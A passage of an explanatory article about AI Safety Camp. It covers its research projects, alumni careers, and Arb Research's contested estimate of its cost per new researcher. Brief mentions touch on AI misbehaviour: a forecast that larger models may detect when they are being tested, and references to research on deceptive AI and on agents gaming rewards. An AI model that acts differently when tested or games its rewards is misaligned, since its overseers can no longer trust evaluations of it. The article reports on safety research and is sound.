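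A model can have a high coefficient and still update by the wrong amount, because a correlation ignores the overall size of the changes. Every model changed its odds too little. For the ten models whose figures the paper tabulates, the slope of observed against predicted changes lay between 0.30 and 0.48, where 1 would be correct. Suppose a model starts with even odds and finds the evidence four times as probable under Austen. It should move to odds of 4 to 1, but with a slope of 0.4 it would move only to about 1.7 to 1. The authors considered measuring the error directly, but a model that gave every word the same probability would get a perfect score.

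The largest model had under 15 billion parameters, and none had the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. It is also unclear whether the probability a model assigns to a phrase reflects a belief it would act on. If the trend continues, the authors expect larger models to be easier to predict but more likely to detect that they are being tested.

The team thanks AI Safety Camp for bringing the authors together and supporting the project. Sohaib Imran proposed the project under two supervisors, and Lancaster University paid for his research position.

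### Experiments in invented worlds

Another AISC10 team tested whether language models can form and test hypotheses without help. *Numberwang* (2025), a January forum post, describes the pilot. Each of 11 models saw three lists of whole numbers that followed a hidden rule, such as "there are no repeated numbers in the list". In each of up to 19 rounds, the model could then propose five lists, learn which of them followed the rule, and revise its guess.

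On average, the models found 11% of the ten rules. Four models found none and five found one. OpenAI's o1-preview found three and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four. About a quarter of the attempts failed because the model didn't answer in the required format. Otherwise, the main problem was confirmation bias. Models often failed to look for lists that would prove them wrong, and some added special cases to a failing rule instead of dropping it.

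Ten rules is a very small sample, and the models had probably seen some of them in training. Claude 3.6 Sonnet judged the final answers, including its own, and was instructed to be fairly lenient. The post compares the results with an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason in which only about 20% of people found the rule, but Wason tested one easy rule and deliberately gave a misleading example.

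The team designed the full test so that memory wouldn't help. A program invents a small world with random names and laws. It might contain objects called zorples, each with a numerical "zibblosity" that doubles when someone "splorficates" the zorple. The model starts without knowing the laws and chooses experiments to run. An automated lab assistant reports the results, and the team checks whether the model has worked out the laws.

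The team found that leading models available by early 2025 could do this, though not yet reliably. The public evidence for this finding is thin. *General Reasoning in LLMs*, an overview by the project lead, gives the conclusion without figures and describes the full write-up as forthcoming. The lead, who writes as eggsyntax, had not posted the write-up on the forum by June 2026. In the overview, the lead was 85% confident that language models would contribute meaningfully to AI research if progress continued as expected.

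By late 2026 language models were doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies and had solved major open problems in mathematics. After the camp team's work, researchers moved on to a less guided version of its question. The camp team had told its models to act as scientists and investigate. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a test in which models explore 15 simulated scenes, 14 of which have one altered law of physics. The models receive no research task or hint, so they have to notice that something is odd before they can investigate it.

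## Where participants went, and how much the camp had to do with it

The organisers count jobs as well as papers. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a funding appeal from around the start of 2025, Ellen reports that alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations. The appeal's itemised list covers 30 organisations and adds up to 29 jobs, one contract, seven internships, four scholars and at least 16 founders, so the 43 must include some positions that aren't ordinary jobs. In about a year the list had grown by ten positions, three of them at groups that campaign to pause or stop AI development.

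The list counts positions, so someone who changed employers can appear twice, and it doesn't show how long anyone stayed. Seven of the positions were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024.

Organisations founded by alumni don't necessarily exist because of the camp. According to the appeal, three came out of conversations there: Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab. The last of these grew out of the AISC8 project on European safety standards. The follow-on grants aren't necessarily due to the camp either. Of the $1.4 million that Ellen traces to camp projects, $305,000 went to one that Ellen leads, an attempt to show formally that artificial general intelligence can't be controlled.

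The organisers have also changed their minds about which jobs count as successes. Their list still includes a job at OpenAI, but in a note below it they call positions there "net negative" and express serious concern about positions at other leading AI companies. In the comments, Ellen wrote that alumni going to work at OpenAI and DeepMind "would be a reason not to donate to us". By contrast, Arb Research cites Rai Pokorny, who moved from software engineering at Google to OpenAI's Superalignment team, as an example of a successful AI safety career, though one in which the camp probably played a smaller part.

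### Five careers

The table lists the camp work and later positions of five people. A year in brackets is the date of the latest information on that position.

| Person | Camp work | Later posts |
|---|---|---|
| David Lindner | AISC2, spiky reward corruption; AISC3, debate between AI systems | Research scientist at Google DeepMind (2026) |
| Lee Sharkey | AISC5, goal misgeneralization | Research engineer at Conjecture; co-founder of Apollo Research; principal investigator at Goodfire (2026) |
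| Marius Hobbhahn | AISC6, survey on moral disagreement | Co-founder of Apollo Research |
| Lucius Bushnaq | AISC6, modularity in neural networks | Apollo Research; research scientist at Goodfire (2026) |
| Fabien Roger | AISC4, AISC5 or AISC6 | Redwood Research (2024) |

Lindner's later work is close to his first camp project. He works on ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI systems, according to *David Lindner*, a profile from MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors. The profile also mentions MONA, a training method meant to stop agents from gaming their rewards over many steps. But he chose to attend two camps within seven months, so he may well have been heading for this career anyway. His employer is also one of the companies the organisers worry about.

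MATS's *Lee Sharkey* lists Sharkey's camp paper among his past research. The table includes Roger because Arb Research picked him as representative of the people whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. In its assessment, Arb names Alex Mallen, then at the research group EleutherAI, as the most impactful of them.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is the clearest case of camp alumni working at the same organisation. By the organisers' count, six alumni have worked there, including both co-founders, Hobbhahn and Sharkey. The organisers first listed only two of the six. Bushnaq told them about others, and Ellen reached six after checking alumni's LinkedIn profiles. In early 2024 Bushnaq thought four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended a camp.

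Bushnaq had a doctorate in physics and was new to AI safety when he joined AISC6. With Avery Griffin and Callum McDougall, he studied why trained networks and living organisms often divide into parts that work fairly independently, and how to define such a part. The project continued for two years after the camp. The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on AI risk, supported it first with $125,000 and later with more grants. Bushnaq then continued the work at Apollo. He said that the camp research still influenced Apollo's work and that the organization's interpretability plans were partly connected to ideas he developed at AISC.

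Bushnaq and Sharkey have since left for Goodfire, an interpretability company. MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq* describes their current work on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler components. Sharkey's team began this work at Apollo. The camp project also aimed to find the parts that make up a network, but many interpretability researchers who never attended AISC have the same goal.

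There is better evidence that the camp influenced Bushnaq himself. In a comment on Ellen's appeal, he wrote that without AISC6 he would probably have found work in AI safety at least a year later, and might never have done so. He knew of no other programme that could have brought him in. He also donated $5,500 to the appeal, which suggests he meant it, though people who feel grateful to a programme may overestimate what it did for them.

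Apollo's founding is harder to credit to the camp. Hobbhahn and Sharkey worked on projects in different editions, and the organisers don't list Apollo among the organisations that came out of camp conversations. Respondents to Arb Research's survey did name Apollo among the later projects they worked on with people from AISC. The camp may have helped Apollo find staff without causing anyone to start it.

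### The Arb Research assessment

In January 2024 Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research published an assessment that covered participants more generally. They tried to estimate how participants' careers differed from what they would have been without the camp. In their model, a field's output depends on the number of researchers, their effort, their productivity and how well the field matches them to projects. They reasoned that a short camp has little long-term effect on the last three, so they focused on how many new researchers it brings into the field.

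They had two sources of data. They sent a survey to participants from all editions and received 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. As people with strong opinions are more likely to answer a survey, they also looked up the careers of 101 people from AISC4 to AISC6, ten more than the camp's own statistics give for those editions. They chose these three because enough time had passed for later publications to appear and because all three took place online. They then narrowed the group in two steps:

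1. They kept people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one piece afterwards, ignoring the camp project and any follow-up to it. This left 21 people (20.8%).
2. They removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, who might well have published anyway. This left 8 people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

In the survey, 4 of the 24 respondents (16.7%) called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research, although the assessment later refers to five. Another 8 said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the rate falls to 4 in 249, or 1.6%. That is a minimum only if the four judged their own histories correctly. Holton considered 7.9% the most reasonable figure and estimated, with 70% confidence, that future camps would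 convert 5 to 10% of participants.

The rate is imprecise because it is based on only eight people. If the camp has the same probability of turning each participant into a researcher, 8 out of 101 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%. That interval accounts only for chance and assumes that Arb classified all eight correctly. Half of them might have become researchers without the camp, which would cut the rate to 4% before allowing for chance.

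### The price of a new researcher

Arb Research then converted the rate into a cost, assuming 100 participants a year:

cost per new researcher = yearly budget ÷ (100 × conversion rate)

The organisers had proposed yearly budgets of between $60,000 and $300,000.

| Yearly budget | 5% become researchers | 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

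The assessment's summary gives the two middle values for the cost per new researcher, $12,000 to $30,000. With the wider range of conversion rates, 4% to 15%, the cost could be from $4,000 to $75,000. The budget matters as much as the conversion rate, and stipends account for most of the difference between a cheap and an expensive edition. According to Ellen, the main fundraiser for AISC10 brought in $65,500. With 156 participants, conversion rates of 5% and 10% would imply about $8,400 and $4,200 per new researcher. However, nobody has measured the rate for an edition that large, and the calculation leaves out the value of participants' and unpaid organisers' time.

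For comparison, Arb Research found that Long-Term Future Fund grants for people learning AI safety skills averaged $53,000 a year, and that supporting a researcher cost about $80,000 a year. The camp would have been competitive on cost even if every training grant had produced a new researcher. But the camp and the grants reach people at different stages, and new researchers still need funding after the camp.

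Holton and Yagudin therefore concluded that creating researchers is a good use of money if the field lacks people, but that more researchers won't help much if it lacks money. They leaned slightly towards creating researchers. A year later, Ellen conceded in the appeal that the field's bottlenecks had "shifted to salary funding and org management", and argued for keeping the camp going partly so that it would be ready if funding and jobs increased. By Arb's reasoning, this makes a low cost per researcher a weaker reason to donate.

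### Disputes over the estimate

Arb Research had ties to the programme it was judging. The organisers commissioned the assessment, and both of Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni. The assessment presents Leech as a typical researcher produced by the camp. Both directors and the organisers could comment before publication. In response to this concern, Ellen said that Holton, the main evaluator, had no connection with the camp and that the organisers had asked for neutral research. A grant evaluator doubted that this was enough, because people rarely make strong negative statements about a client, even when they try to be independent. Ellen agreed and thought readers should take the assessment "with a grain of salt". Readers can't repeat the assessment's last step, because it names only two of the eight people.

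A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group. People who apply to an AI safety programme already care about AI safety, and some would publish on it whether or not they got in. Arb Research acknowledges this and tries to address it with its second filter, which removes people with research experience. That excludes those most likely to have succeeded alone, but it leaves in determined beginners who would have found another way into the field. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better test. There should be enough of them, since AISC10 received 405 applications.

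Arb's filters would also miss some people the camp affected, such as someone who goes into policy or runs an organisation and never publishes, or an experienced machine learning researcher who turns to safety because of the camp. They also don't count the benefit of getting someone into the field sooner, which several alumni described in comments on the appeal by Ellen. JJ Hepburn, who attended AISC3 and later joined Linsefors at AI Safety Support, thought the camp had brought forward his full-time work by at least 18 months. Ariel Gil of AI Standards Lab guessed at least a year. These estimates are rough and come from people supporting a fundraiser, but they suggest that counting conversions leaves out part of the benefit.

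Some of the credit for that benefit belongs to other programmes. One alumnus spent four months on an AISC project while taking an online course in AI safety, attended MATS twice, and then became an independent researcher. If the camp, the course and MATS each claimed one new researcher, they would count the same person three times. Linsefors agreed that credit is hard to divide and said the organisers had asked Arb to ask alumni about this for a second report.

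Another critic argued that the editions differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be judged together. Holton shared this concern and said he relied mainly on AISC4 to AISC6 because of it. Those three editions still differed in length, and all took place before the camp switched to research leads. The estimate for future camps therefore assumes that beginners with a research lead do about as well as earlier participants did. The grant evaluator rejected that assumption because of doubts about the 2023 leads. Holton suggested repeating the analysis on AISC8, which was larger and had a single format.

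The researcher who criticised the camp's publication record also objected to judging it by the number of researchers it produced. Because a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, a programme that produced one exceptional researcher could be worth more than one that produced ten average ones. Linsefors agreed and said the camp has some very successful alumni, but she was less sure how many of them would have succeeded without it. If most of the value comes from a few people, the camp's effect depends on what those few would otherwise have done, so individual cases such as Bushnaq's matter more. Arb Research did not judge the quality of anyone's research and warned that doing so could change its conclusion.

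Holton later tried a measure that takes some account of quality, and its result varied greatly with the assumptions. At $30,000 per researcher and ten years of good work from each, $1 million buys about 333 years of research. Discounting later years by 20% a year reduces ten years to about 4.5, and counting only the half of alumni who become scientists halves the total again:

333 × 0.45 ÷ 2 ≈ 75 years of research per $1 million

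If new researchers took three years to get established, Holton added, the figure would halve once more.

### What participants got out of it

Judging the camp by a count of new researchers also assumes that producing them is its main benefit. In 2022 Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed some participants and mentors to find out what the camp was good for. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* lists the rough weights he gave the camp's benefits before and after the interviews.

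| Benefit | Steiner's weight before | Steiner's weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether research suits you | Not given | 35% |
| Showing your skills to employers and collaborators | 35% | 30% |
| The research itself | 25% | 15% |
| Learning | 15% | Not given |

These weights are Steiner's impressions, not measurements, and the post doesn't include the number of people who took part. Interviewees had picked projects they found exciting, but they knew the time was short and mainly wanted to make something they could be proud of. They often valued what they learned about themselves more than what they learned about AI. Arb's survey supports the point about showing skills. Of its 20 respondents, 14 had mentioned their camp work in later applications, and two thought it had been crucial to getting grants or jobs.

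Some interviewees found that alignment research wasn't for them, which Steiner counted as a success. Arb's method would count these people as failures, although leaving early may save them years in work that doesn't suit them. Interviewees got little from their mentors, most of whom had little time to spend with them. They tended to prefer working remotely, though they hadn't tried both formats. One alumnus of the 2018 camp disagreed. For him, the main benefit was the encouragement to think of himself as someone who could do alignment research, and he guessed that this encouragement was twenty times stronger in person.

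Steiner's interviews also give a reason to be cautious about the camp's effect on careers. Most participants had already spent one to three years thinking about AI alignment, often through independent study and local groups. Several left with new research ideas and more confidence that they could contribute, but Steiner pointed out that people who join such a programme are already becoming more involved in AI safety. In Arb's survey, twice as many people said the camp had nudged them along as said it was pivotal.

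More recent evidence is mostly individual accounts. AI Safety Camp reported that some AISC10 projects had helped team members move into full-time AI safety work. Marcel Mir joined AISC9 soon after a law degree and worked on documenting the data used to train AI models. In a comment on Ellen's appeal, he called the camp his "gate into AI governance" and said he was about to join the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels. Tristan Williams, who led another AISC9 project, said that two members of his team had switched their focus to AI safety, but that he had "no idea" what they would have done otherwise.

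AI Safety Camp's appeals for its twelfth edition, in 2026, mention jobs and new organisations but give no updated totals. Erik Leklem, who was leaving a US government career in national security for AI safety, wrote in support that the camp had been a big part of "further activating" him to make the change. His project was about designing mass movements for safe AI, so a count of first research publications might never include him.
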